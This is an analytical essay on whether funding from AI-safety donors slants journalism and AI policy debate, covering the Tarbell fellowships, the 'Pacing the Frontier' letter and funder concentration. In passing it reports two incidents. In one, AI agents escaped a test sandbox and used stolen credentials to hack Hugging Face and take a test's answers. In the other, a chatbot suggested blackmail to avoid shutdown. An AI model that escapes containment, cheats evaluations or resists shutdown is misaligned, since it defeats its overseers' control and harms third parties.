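Its best evidence concerned the number of reporters. NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow about a month before it announced major layoffs, reportedly for budget reasons. NBC might not have hired another AI reporter with its own money, so the grant probably increased the amount of AI coverage, but this doesn't show whether the coverage was fair.

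### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

The clearest disclosure failure also involved the NBC fellow, who reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The groups in the story included the Future of Life Institute, which had given money to Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

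NBC should have included the disclosure from the start, because readers of an article about a dispute can reasonably expect to know that one side helps fund the reporter's salary. The institute's grant was a tiny part of Tarbell's income, and nothing suggests that it affected the story. The Examiner mentioned the disclosure without saying that NBC had added it late.

OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, called it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, said that fellows worked under the newsrooms' own editors, but none would discuss it on the record.

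Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the organization had no part in coverage decisions. She is a former executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows.

Tani thought the fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some of them positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advised editors to think twice before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view. His outlet, Semafor, had hosted a fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

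OpenAI also funds journalism. In July 2026 it renewed a $5 million deal with the American Journalism Project, which supports local news (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). Two months later it gave another $10 million, half of it in credits for its products, to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026). These programmes mainly help newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell pays people to report on it. But a newsroom that depends on OpenAI's money also has a reason to cover the company less critically.

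### Who are the 80 journalists?

On 14 May 2026 the New York Post claimed that effective altruism had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms. The article, which the blog Awesome Capital copied under the title *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded* (2026), contains no list of names, no dates and no explanation of how the Post counted the journalists.

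The 80 can't all have been Tarbell fellows working in newsrooms that month. The centre had 16 fellows in its 2025 class, whose placements were just ending, and seven in the class before. Even if all seven had stayed for a second year, there would have been only 23. At least 57 must have been former fellows, past grant recipients, or journalists from other programmes.

The Post also named the Omidyar Network's Reporters in Residence and the AI Accountability Network at the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting around the world. The Post said the Centre for Effective Altruism endorses both programmes. The AI Accountability Network's latest class has nine fellows. If its four earlier classes were about the same size, they would add 36 journalists and bring the total to 59. The Post may have reached 80 in roughly this way, but only by counting people whose funding had ended.

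Adding the Pulitzer Center's fellows to effective altruism's side would also conflate two camps that disagree about AI. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* criticizes technology companies for pushing "extinction narratives". The Ford Foundation's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* records $525,000 for training journalists so that policy debates would focus on "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". Those scenarios are presumably the ones Tarbell's donors worry about.

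"Embedded" is also misleading. The Pulitzer Center's fellowship gives each journalist up to $25,000 for an investigation rather than placing a salaried reporter on a newsroom's staff, and several of its current fellows are freelancers.

The Post's most prominent example is Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist who is not a fellow. The Post correctly reported that he has recommended GiveWell to his readers and that Vox, which he co-founded, received $200,000 from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation for a section on effective altruism. It also reported that Klein got a speaking engagement at the University of California, Berkeley, after Coefficient Giving had given the university more than $50 million. Berkeley is a very large university that invites many speakers, so the money explains very little about why it invited Klein.

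The article also claimed, without giving an example, that reporters from the three programmes frequently endorse Anthropic. The programmes did not respond to the Post.

### What was divided to get $7,600?

In June 2026 The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* claimed that Tarbell pays journalists an average of more than $7,600 per article it funds. It attributed the figure to the centre's "own public accounting" but showed no calculation.

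The $7,600 figure most likely comes from Tarbell's reporting grants, which are separate from the fellowships and range from $1,000 to $20,000, the same maximum that The Dossier gives. The centre committed about $400,000 over four years, largely through small programmes of this kind, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That total can't include fellows' salaries, because 16 fellows at even $50,000 each would cost $800,000. If $7,600 is the average grant, $400,000 would fund about 53 grants, which is a plausible number for the period.

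Roush (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* that the money can cover any reporting cost as well as the journalist's time, so some of it may go on travel or records. A single grant could also pay for more than one story. The average grant of $7,600 is therefore not a fee for an article. The reporter may keep most of it or very little, but The Dossier's readers would assume the reporter keeps most of it.

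The Dossier argues more convincingly that a funder can influence coverage by choosing which pitches to support, without editing the articles. A panel of judges scores the applications, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Stephen Downes, a commentator on education and technology, had made the same point about the fellowship, writing that Tarbell exercises its influence when it chooses the winners.

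Critics are right that choosing whom to fund is a form of power, and the firewall between donors and editorial content doesn't limit it. How much this matters depends on what the judges look for. Tarbell's June 2026 call invited stories about AI companies, policy, governments and armed forces, jobs and China, along with explainers. A reporter could write a sympathetic or hostile article on any of these. The list does favour accountability reporting, which tends to be critical of whoever it covers, including Anthropic.

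The Dossier also wrote that readers have "no way of knowing" that a donor's foundation paid for a story. Yet it began by quoting the line naming Tarbell as the funder, which appears at the end of such stories. To identify the donor, readers would have to look up who funds Tarbell, which takes a minute or two.

### From effective altruists to "Anthropic allies"

By late summer the accusation had shifted from the effective-altruist movement to Anthropic. On 4 August 2026, Briceno (2026) said in the Fox News article *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* that outlets including Time and The Verge weren't telling readers that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor paid some of their AI reporters. On 17 September, the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

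The investors are Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who together provide most of Tarbell's funding. Calling them "allies" also implies that they fund journalism to help Anthropic. If so, the coverage they fund would probably target Anthropic's rivals and be less critical of Anthropic's own conduct.

Some of Tarbell's work doesn't fit the claim that grants steer coverage. Its news site, Transformer, raised the problem of Anthropic's staff donating to the company's outside reviewers. A publication serving Anthropic's interests probably wouldn't have run that story, though one article can't rule out a milder bias.

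Fox's complaint about disclosure is valid whatever the donors intended. When a reporter covers Anthropic and their salary comes largely from an Anthropic investor, readers should know about the conflict, and a label naming only Tarbell doesn't explain it. The failure at NBC is better documented than those Fox alleged at Time and The Verge, because NBC corrected its story. Tarbell could prevent most of these disputes by making disclosure a condition of every placement.

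### A fair test of slant

To find out whether Tarbell's money slants the news, researchers would need to compare fellows' stories with stories by colleagues at the same outlet, on the same beat, in the same months. If 60% of a fellow's stories about AI were critical, that would mean little unless the figure for those colleagues were quite different, such as 30%. The people scoring the stories shouldn't know who wrote them, and they should record which risks and sources appear as well as the tone.

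Even a large gap might only show that Tarbell picks reporters who were already critical. Researchers could check the fellows' earlier work or follow finalists who narrowly missed a place. They would also need to compare each outlet's AI coverage before and after a fellow arrived, because the fellowship could change how much an outlet covers AI without making any story less fair.

The Examiner's 2025 review looked only at fellows, so it couldn't show whether their coverage differed from other reporters'. The Post and The Dossier made no comparison either, and no one else appears to have published one. The closest thing to a comparison is a comment on Manifund by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows had contacted for articles. He thought they often asked better questions and made fewer errors than their senior colleagues. But he was explaining why he had recommended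 a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, he works in the field they cover, and accurate reporting can still be unbalanced.

Another sympathetic reviewer there, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, wasn't sure that people trying to do this work needed fellowships, since there was already plenty of technology reporting and more every day. If he is right, Tarbell has had less influence than its critics and donors suppose.

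The question will soon matter more because Tarbell's grants are growing. In October 2026 it pledged to spend $10 million on newsrooms and large reporting projects by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). That is 25 times what it had committed in smaller grants over four years. NPR, the American public radio network, will get $250,000 for a desk that covers AI, politics and money. That beat includes Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest donor, so how the desk covers it will be a good test of the firewall.

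The fund's first grant, $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Newton had been on the panel that judges Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, according to Creative Writing News. The two programmes are separate, and there is no sign that Newton had any say in the podcast's award. Roose said that Tarbell hadn't interfered when Newton worked with it before. Still, an organisation that funds accountability reporting should expect questions when it gives a large grant to someone who has judged its other grants, and Tarbell would do well to publish how it made the decision.

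### Creators paid to warn about AI

Online creators have fewer editors between them and a sponsor. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that AI safety groups were paying creators with large followings to make videos about AI. One of these groups was ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of SciShow, YouTuber Hank Green's science channel, drew 1.8 million.

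The money clearly bought an audience here, but nobody has shown that the newspaper fellowships did the same. Green did not end up agreeing with the case for AI risk. He said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions.

Some of the support comes with conditions on content. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced creators, required 60% of what they made in that time to be about AI's effects on society. Creators could meet the quota with videos about jobs, without mentioning extinction, but it still controlled their output much more directly than anything in Tarbell's rules. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects in about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

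Creators have a strong incentive to be alarming even without a sponsor. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the Berkeley audience about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, it reached 10 million views.

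The Philadelphia Inquirer called Green's SciShow episode a paid post, but it didn't say whether he or the other creators had told their viewers who was paying. The article therefore documents large-scale sponsorship but doesn't show that anyone hid it. The videos are public, so anyone could easily check whether they name a sponsor.

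## The charge that the 2026 call for an AI slowdown was coordinated

Critics of the Tarbell Center argued that donors had tilted news coverage. On 29 October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the more serious charge that effective altruists had planned that summer's push for slower AI development. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026) described a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. According to Wang, people in the movement had used a security incident at OpenAI and an open letter by AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", to gain "inordinate influence" over the debate.

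Wang's dates are right. Two nonprofits did help organise the letter, and a leader of one of them has been close to effective altruism for about a decade. But Wang misdescribed what the signatories asked for and got another organiser's career wrong. The timing he relies on fits a shared reaction to alarming news almost as well as it fits a plan.

### Eight days in July

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two models, one of them unreleased, exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts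 AI models, and take the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running on them. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. Lieu's press release cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill. Later that day Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Wang links to the text of both bills on Congress's website.

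The letter came out on Tuesday 28 July. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), showed 1,171 a day later, and the software developer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 in early August. Wang's figure of 1,300 is about right for August but too high for 28 July. He also wrote that the signatories came from "each" of America's leading AI companies, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was conspicuously missing.

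Wang's more important mistake was to write that the signatories called on the government to slow AI development down. They had asked it to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later, but left open whether anyone should. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". A few clearly did want to go slower, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who said so in a comment on the letter's website. Pirate Wires had made the same mistake as Wang in August, when it described the employees as asking the White House to slow their companies down.

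### Who gave money to Lieu and Obernolte

Wang said that both congressmen had accepted donations from Anthropic, which ranked second among Lieu's contributors and first among Obernolte's. Wang took the rankings from OpenSecrets, a site that tracks political money and credits a company with gifts from its political action committee, its employees and their families. The donations can't have come from Anthropic's own funds, because American law bars companies from giving to federal candidates.

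Anthropic set up such a committee, AnthroPAC, on 3 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that employees fund it voluntarily and may each give up to $5,000 a year. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026), a page built from federal filings, lists $3,500 each for Lieu and Obernolte and $2,500 for Moran. The company's own election money went to Public First Action. Readers could easily have taken "donations from Anthropic" to mean that the company had paid the two men directly, though the phrase is a common shorthand for committee money like this, and the committee does exist to serve the company's interests in Washington.

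The sums are also too ordinary to show that anyone was part of a plan. By December, AnthroPAC had given $198,250 to 81 candidates, 43 of them Republicans and 38 Democrats. Twenty-five of them, including Chuck Schumer and the House Republican whip, Tom Emmer, got $3,500 each. Companies often give money this way to legislators whose committees matter to them. Transformer gives no dates for the gifts to candidates, so it's unclear whether Lieu and Obernolte received theirs before or after they introduced their bills.

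Both men had their own reasons to act. Lieu had proposed limits on AI long before AnthroPAC existed, including a 2023 bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Obernolte was amending a bill he already had. He has also long favoured a federal law that would override state AI laws. Encode, one of the two nonprofits behind the letter, spent much of 2026 campaigning against such a law, and one of its directors publicly urged Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts congresswoman, to oppose it. Any coordination between Obernolte and Encode would have taken place while they opposed each other on one of the year's main questions in AI policy.

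### Guidelight's leaders

Guidelight AI Standards was the other nonprofit. Wang tried to connect its leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to effective altruism by citing their careers and donations.

He succeeded with Hedley, who opened an account on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2015, spoke at the movement's San Francisco conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. On this evidence alone, it is fair to say that effective altruists helped to organise the letter.

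Wang added that Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. That fund collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley joined Longview, so the grant has no bearing on him. Wang also noted that Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and has an account on the Effective Altruism Forum. The advisory role is a weak tie, and the forum account is hardly evidence, since anybody can open one.

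Wang was wrong about Adler. He wrote that Adler had "worked at" the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and that a "fellow effective altruist", Jason Crawford, had founded it. But the Roots of Progress Institute (2025) introduced Adler as one of 31 fellows on a writing programme, chosen from more than 400 applicants. The institute's *Applications are now open for the 2025 Roots of Progress Blog-Building Intensive* (2025) describes a ten-week programme. The other fellows wrote about subjects such as precision agriculture, railways and nuclear power. One was a junior fellow at the Ayn Rand Institute, named after a novelist who opposed altruism.

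Crawford isn't an effective altruist either. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange with Clara Collier in the magazine Asterisk, he called himself "neither a utilitarian nor an altruist". He said his own movement is excited about what could go right with new technology, while effective altruism always worries about what could go wrong. He wanted companies to test AI models thoroughly before release, but opposed licences for training runs and any new agency to approve models. He did say that both movements overlap with the rationalist community, so a mapmaker could probably find people the two have in common, but calling him an effective altruist would still misrepresent his position.

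Adler's career explains his part in the letter much better. He worked at OpenAI for four years and led its evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Steven Adler*. In January 2025, after leaving OpenAI and 18 months before the attack on Hugging Face, he publicly called the race to build artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble" (Nolan 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Given that history, he would probably have helped with a letter about pacing AI whether or not a movement asked him to.

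Wang's last point about Adler was that Adler donated to the Jobs and Democracy PAC on 22 April 2026. The committee gets most of its money from Public First and so, indirectly, from Anthropic. The donation shows that Adler and Anthropic both wanted to elect candidates who favour AI safeguards. But Adler gave money to the committee and didn't receive any from it, and two donors can support the same cause without ever having spoken to each other.

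### Encode and its donors

Wang linked Encode to effective altruism through its donors. Encode publicly names its supporters, including Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. This tie is real, but Encode shares it with dozens of other groups.

Encode's history makes it a poor fit for a centrally run network. Sneha Revanur founded it as a youth organisation six years ago, when she was 15. It has since built a coalition that includes conservative family groups, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers, according to the description on Encode's press page of an interview with Revanur. It helped pass SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York.

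Encode has a closer connection to the AI safety field than a shared donor. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, used to work for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which has an interest in the same laws. Calvin therefore probably knows the people on Wang's map and agrees with many of them, but that doesn't establish whether they planned anything together in July.

### What the timing can prove

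In Wang's timeline, an incident, two bills and a letter all fall within eight days. Events also cluster when many people react to the same news, so the timing is weak evidence of coordination.

The letter's timing is only weak evidence of a hidden plan, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a plan. Suppose also that a letter within a week of the incident was 90% likely if there was a plan, and still 60% likely if there wasn't, because many employees were frightened. The timing is then 1.5 times as likely under a plan, so the person's estimate should rise from 10% to about 14%.

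Suppose an email from June turned up in which the organisers and a congressional office agreed to use the next accident to promote a slowdown. If the chance of such an email surfacing were 20% if there was a plan and 0.1% if there wasn't, the email would be 200 times as likely with a plan as without one. The 10% probability of a plan should then rise to about 96%. A serious investigation needs evidence of this second kind.

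| What a shared plan would leave behind | What Wang's timeline and ties show |
|---|---|
| A draft from before 21 July that was written for use after an incident | No draft of the letter; an earlier version of Obernolte's bill, which he could have written for any number of reasons |
| Messages in which organisers, donors or congressional offices agree on dates | None |
| A joint budget, or a grant for this campaign | None; the grants went to organisations, in some cases years earlier |
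| A division of tasks | Two nonprofits gave "organizational support" to the letter, which they did openly |
| Events close together | Yes, but a common reaction would also produce this |

Work on the letter may well have begun before 21 July. The letter is about companies automating AI research and doesn't mention Hugging Face or the escape. Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace that kind of progress, and it pointed to the connection when it endorsed the letter. A week would also have been a short time to collect more than a thousand signatures, including those of chief scientists at rival companies.

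If so, "premeditated" is literally true of the letter, but the rest of Wang's story becomes harder to believe. People already preparing a letter about automated research had not built it around a break-in. They may have hurried to publish while people were paying attention, as campaigners usually do, but they did not choose the incident or the date OpenAI disclosed it.

Every open letter takes some coordination, because somebody has to write it and ask people to sign. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed under his real name, but the organisers thought it would be cooler to list his pseudonym. Mowshowitz, who admired the letter, thought the organisers had focused on recruiting senior people and had kept the wording ambiguous so that people with different views could sign. In the same month, technology companies, including rivals of Anthropic, published a letter defending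 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Anthropic didn't sign it.

The list of signatories partly supports Wang. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, 546 Anthropic employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, almost 10% of the company, compared with about 3% of OpenAI and 2% of Google DeepMind. People close to Anthropic may have done much of the recruiting, or Anthropic may employ more people who worry about AI. But another 549 signatories worked for OpenAI or Google, and it's hard to see why so many of them would help a competitor's political project.

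The signatories gave quite different reasons. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before he joined OpenAI, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Another OpenAI signatory, addressing accelerationist followers, promised to fight a permanent pause. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

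The incident also changed the behaviour of people who were not plausibly acting on effective altruists' orders. Sam Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios. Companies also had a commercial reason to want the government involved, since one that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. That reason deserves some suspicion, but it doesn't depend on effective altruism.

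Wang's claim about "inordinate influence" is also doubtful. The signatories addressed their request to the American government, which was attacking effective altruism by name within two months.

### Humans First and its missing founders

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a similar charge against Humans First, a group that holds town halls and promotes state laws on AI. It calls the group a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists built to win over conservatives. Its evidence is somewhat better than Wang's because it concerns who set the group up.

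According to The Dossier, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated Humans First in California while working at the Center for AI Safety, and created a related lobbying organisation two months later. The group's website does not mention them. It used to list Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, as a co-founder, and now lists him as a senior fellow. If this is accurate, conservatives who come to a town hall have a fair complaint, because a group that says it puts AI's future in the hands of "everyday people" should tell them that staff of an established AI safety organisation founded it.

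A front must also have someone behind it who directs or funds it, and The Dossier doesn't establish that Humans First did. The $12 million it mentions went from Coefficient Giving to the Center for AI Safety, and The Dossier traces none of that money to Humans First. Zhang and Agarwal may have started the group on their employer's behalf or on their own initiative. The accounts of Humans First, or an email from the centre's managers, could show which.

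The Dossier also cited a meeting as evidence. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, invited Allen to a private gathering in Manhattan and then to a conference at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. About 90 political and civic leaders attended the conference, which produced a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the AFL-CIO trade union federation and the Progressive Democrats of America signed it.

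The declaration was coordinated, since people met, agreed on a text, signed it and published it. The Dossier accepts that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine and that the organisers "didn't build these views". If so, the declaration brought together people who already agreed, and it is misleading to call the whole movement fake.

The Dossier's other main claim, that Humans First is a vehicle for censorship, has even less support. The article quotes no bill or proposal from the group that would restrict what AI systems may say. It relies on the argument that effective altruists use the word "safety" to mean control of speech. Ted Cruz raised the same suspicion in his 2024 letters, also without citing a specific rule.

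### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Wang and The Dossier had to work from public records, but OpenAI could demand private ones. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing to stop it from becoming a conventional for-profit company, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plans. It suspected that Musk, who owned a rival AI company, was paying or directing some of them.

A sheriff's deputy delivered one of these to Calvin, of Encode, at his home while he was having dinner with his wife, according to Encode's press page. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him who funded the group and which journalists and congressional offices he had talked to about the restructuring.

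Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the demands. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating. Asking about Musk's money was reasonable in that case. It's much harder to see why OpenAI needed messages to legislators about SB 53, a bill that would regulate OpenAI and that Encode was openly supporting.

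Encode and the Midas Project both said they had no money from Musk, and no document has surfaced showing that he directed either of them. The Future of Life Institute's financial tie to him was a gift he made in 2015, by then a decade old. The lack of a public result isn't conclusive, because nonprofits can object to a subpoena and outsiders rarely see what lawyers exchange. Still, OpenAI had a stronger motive than any journalist to find a hidden sponsor, and it had the legal power to ask for messages and payment records. If it had found one, it would have had strong reason to say so at the trial.

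The trial in Oakland ended in 2026, when the jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had waited too long to sue. The jury therefore never had to decide who was behind OpenAI's critics. In July, about nine months after Calvin made his subpoena public, OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that Encode had helped organise.

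## What independent evidence says about shared plans

OpenAI used its subpoenas to look for one sponsor behind many critics. Donors, academics and people in the AI safety field have studied the same groups for other reasons, usually to find funding gaps or help newcomers find work, so their counts are a useful check on the critics' maps. One couple supplies a very large share of the money. But the groups disagree about most of the big questions in AI policy, which doesn't fit the idea of a single plan. A more plausible worry is that the main funder affects which sides of those disagreements can pay for staff in Washington.

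### The largest funder's share

At the end of 2024, Benjamin Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He added that groups funded by Good Ventures often got 80% of their budgets from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation".

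Together, his two figures suggest a divided field. If Good Ventures supplied exactly half of the field's money, and 80% of the budget of every group it backed, those groups would have had about 63% of the total. The other 37% would have gone to groups with no Good Ventures funding.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving provided $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the funders it lists gave in 2025, or about 72%. For 2026, it projects $1 billion out of about $1.8 billion, or 56%.

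A third source points to a lower share. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year and estimated that this was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient committed $168 million that year, which would be 22% to 37% of the total. The $168 million may leave out policy grants, so the true share was probably higher. Coefficient acknowledges that it and Good Ventures make up a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy.

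| Year | Largest funder's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 50% | Todd's estimate |
| 2024 | 22% to 37% | Coefficient's commitments, divided by the total its climate comparison implies |
| 2025 | About 72% | Giving listed in the funder bulletin |
| 2026 | About 56% | Expected giving listed in the funder bulletin |

The methods differ too much to conclude that the share rose between 2024 and 2025. The fall from 72% to 56% is more meaningful because both figures come from one table, but the 56% is a forecast. It assumes, for example, that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, would move as much money in the second half of 2026 as in the first.

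Much of the expected fall in Coefficient's share also comes from one new donor, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and was due to give $250 million in 2026. Without it, Coefficient's share would fall only to about 65%. A safety group that replaces Moskovitz's money with the OpenAI Foundation's would depend less on one couple but more on the value of a company it may want to criticise. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* makes a similar point about the expected wave of donations from Anthropic and OpenAI shareholders, since a crash in AI shares would also shrink the budget for checking AI companies.

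All these estimates cover philanthropy only. AI companies and governments also pay for safety research, so Coefficient's share of the whole field is smaller.

### Counting the organisations

In spring 2026 MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, paid a contractor to list every organisation in the field with its headcount and annual spending. MATS planned to publish the totals later. The contractor found one man in senior positions at four organisations. He had been funding safety groups for years, and some of them had given him a leadership or advisory role as a result. A critic could fairly link him to all four on a map of influence, but anyone adding up their headcounts would have counted him four times.

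Budgets were also hard to separate. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient administer grants and manages expenses for 26 research groups, so some of the money in its accounts belongs to others. The contractor also found groups with purposes so different that it's hard to imagine a plan that would need all of them, from designing chips that could help enforce AI rules to bringing Buddhist ideas into AI development.

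The field also has its own public map, on AISafety.com, which sorts organisations and projects into 16 categories and keeps a graveyard for those that have closed. When its makers released a new version, a reader asked whether they had left out the Tarbell Center on purpose. They had not, and they added it. The listing may be unwelcome to Tarbell's fellows, whom critics often accuse of working for the cause. Still, people trying to hide a network would be unlikely to maintain a public directory of it.

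The policy side of AI safety is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 49 organisations doing non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, with 500 full-time staff in total, though this side of the field had been growing by roughly 30% a year. In a group that small, many people will have worked together or applied to the same funders, so an influence map will show many connections whether or not anyone is directing the group.

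In a review commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens identified 77 organisations working on AI policy or on what AI will mean for animals. The review's executive summary estimates that work to get safety ideas adopted, such as drafting bills and briefing officials, received less than a tenth as much money as research. Dickens also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate.

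This is evidence against the view that the donors were mainly paying for a lobbying campaign. A donor with a fixed plan for legislation would presumably have hired more people to promote it. But the estimates are rough. Dickens also favours a moratorium on the most advanced AI and wants more advocacy, so he had a reason to notice the shortage. His review predates the tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic gave to election groups in 2026.

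### How like-minded are they?

People who have taken the same courses tend to use the same arguments, and the largest funder has paid for many of the courses. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* says the funder's early work, from 2015, focused on building institutions and "supporting talent pipelines". One grantee, BlueDot Impact, has trained more than 4,500 people in its online courses, nine times the number who worked full-time in the non-technical field in 2025. MATS, another grantee, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

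These programmes are probably the best evidence that the funder has made the field more uniform. But any funder would pay for them if a subject had no university departments, and students can reject what they read. Researchers could measure a course's effect by comparing how its students' views changed with how the views of applicants who just missed a place changed over the same period.

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* is an academic history of donors to work on extreme AI risks, written by Siméon Campos, who founded an AI safety nonprofit, and Daniel Schiff, an AI policy scholar. They report that Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million to the field by 2023. They write that its money let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", including fellowships, conferences and new organisations.

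Campos and Schiff also describe a change of leadership. Until about 2015, the dominant ideas came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, where many people thought making advanced AI safe would be extremely difficult. Influence then moved to a more optimistic group that included Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky. This group expected AI to improve gradually and wanted to work closely with the companies building it. Open Philanthropy became the field's main grantmaker soon afterwards. Campos and Schiff relied on published sources and didn't measure how much of the change was due to Open Philanthropy's money. Rapid progress in AI could have made the optimists' practical research more attractive anyway.

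A larger quantitative study concerns a different division, between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers and examined who had written papers together.

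In the study, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two people from the same camp. Its other figures imply that random pairing would have put about 51% of links inside a camp, so the divide is real. This counts against Ted Cruz's letters, which lumped the two camps together, and against the New York Post's list of 80 journalists.

However, the 83.1% figure describes people who are clearly in one camp, and 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The published percentages fit together exactly if every link is either between a safety author and an ethics author or between two authors from the same camp. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

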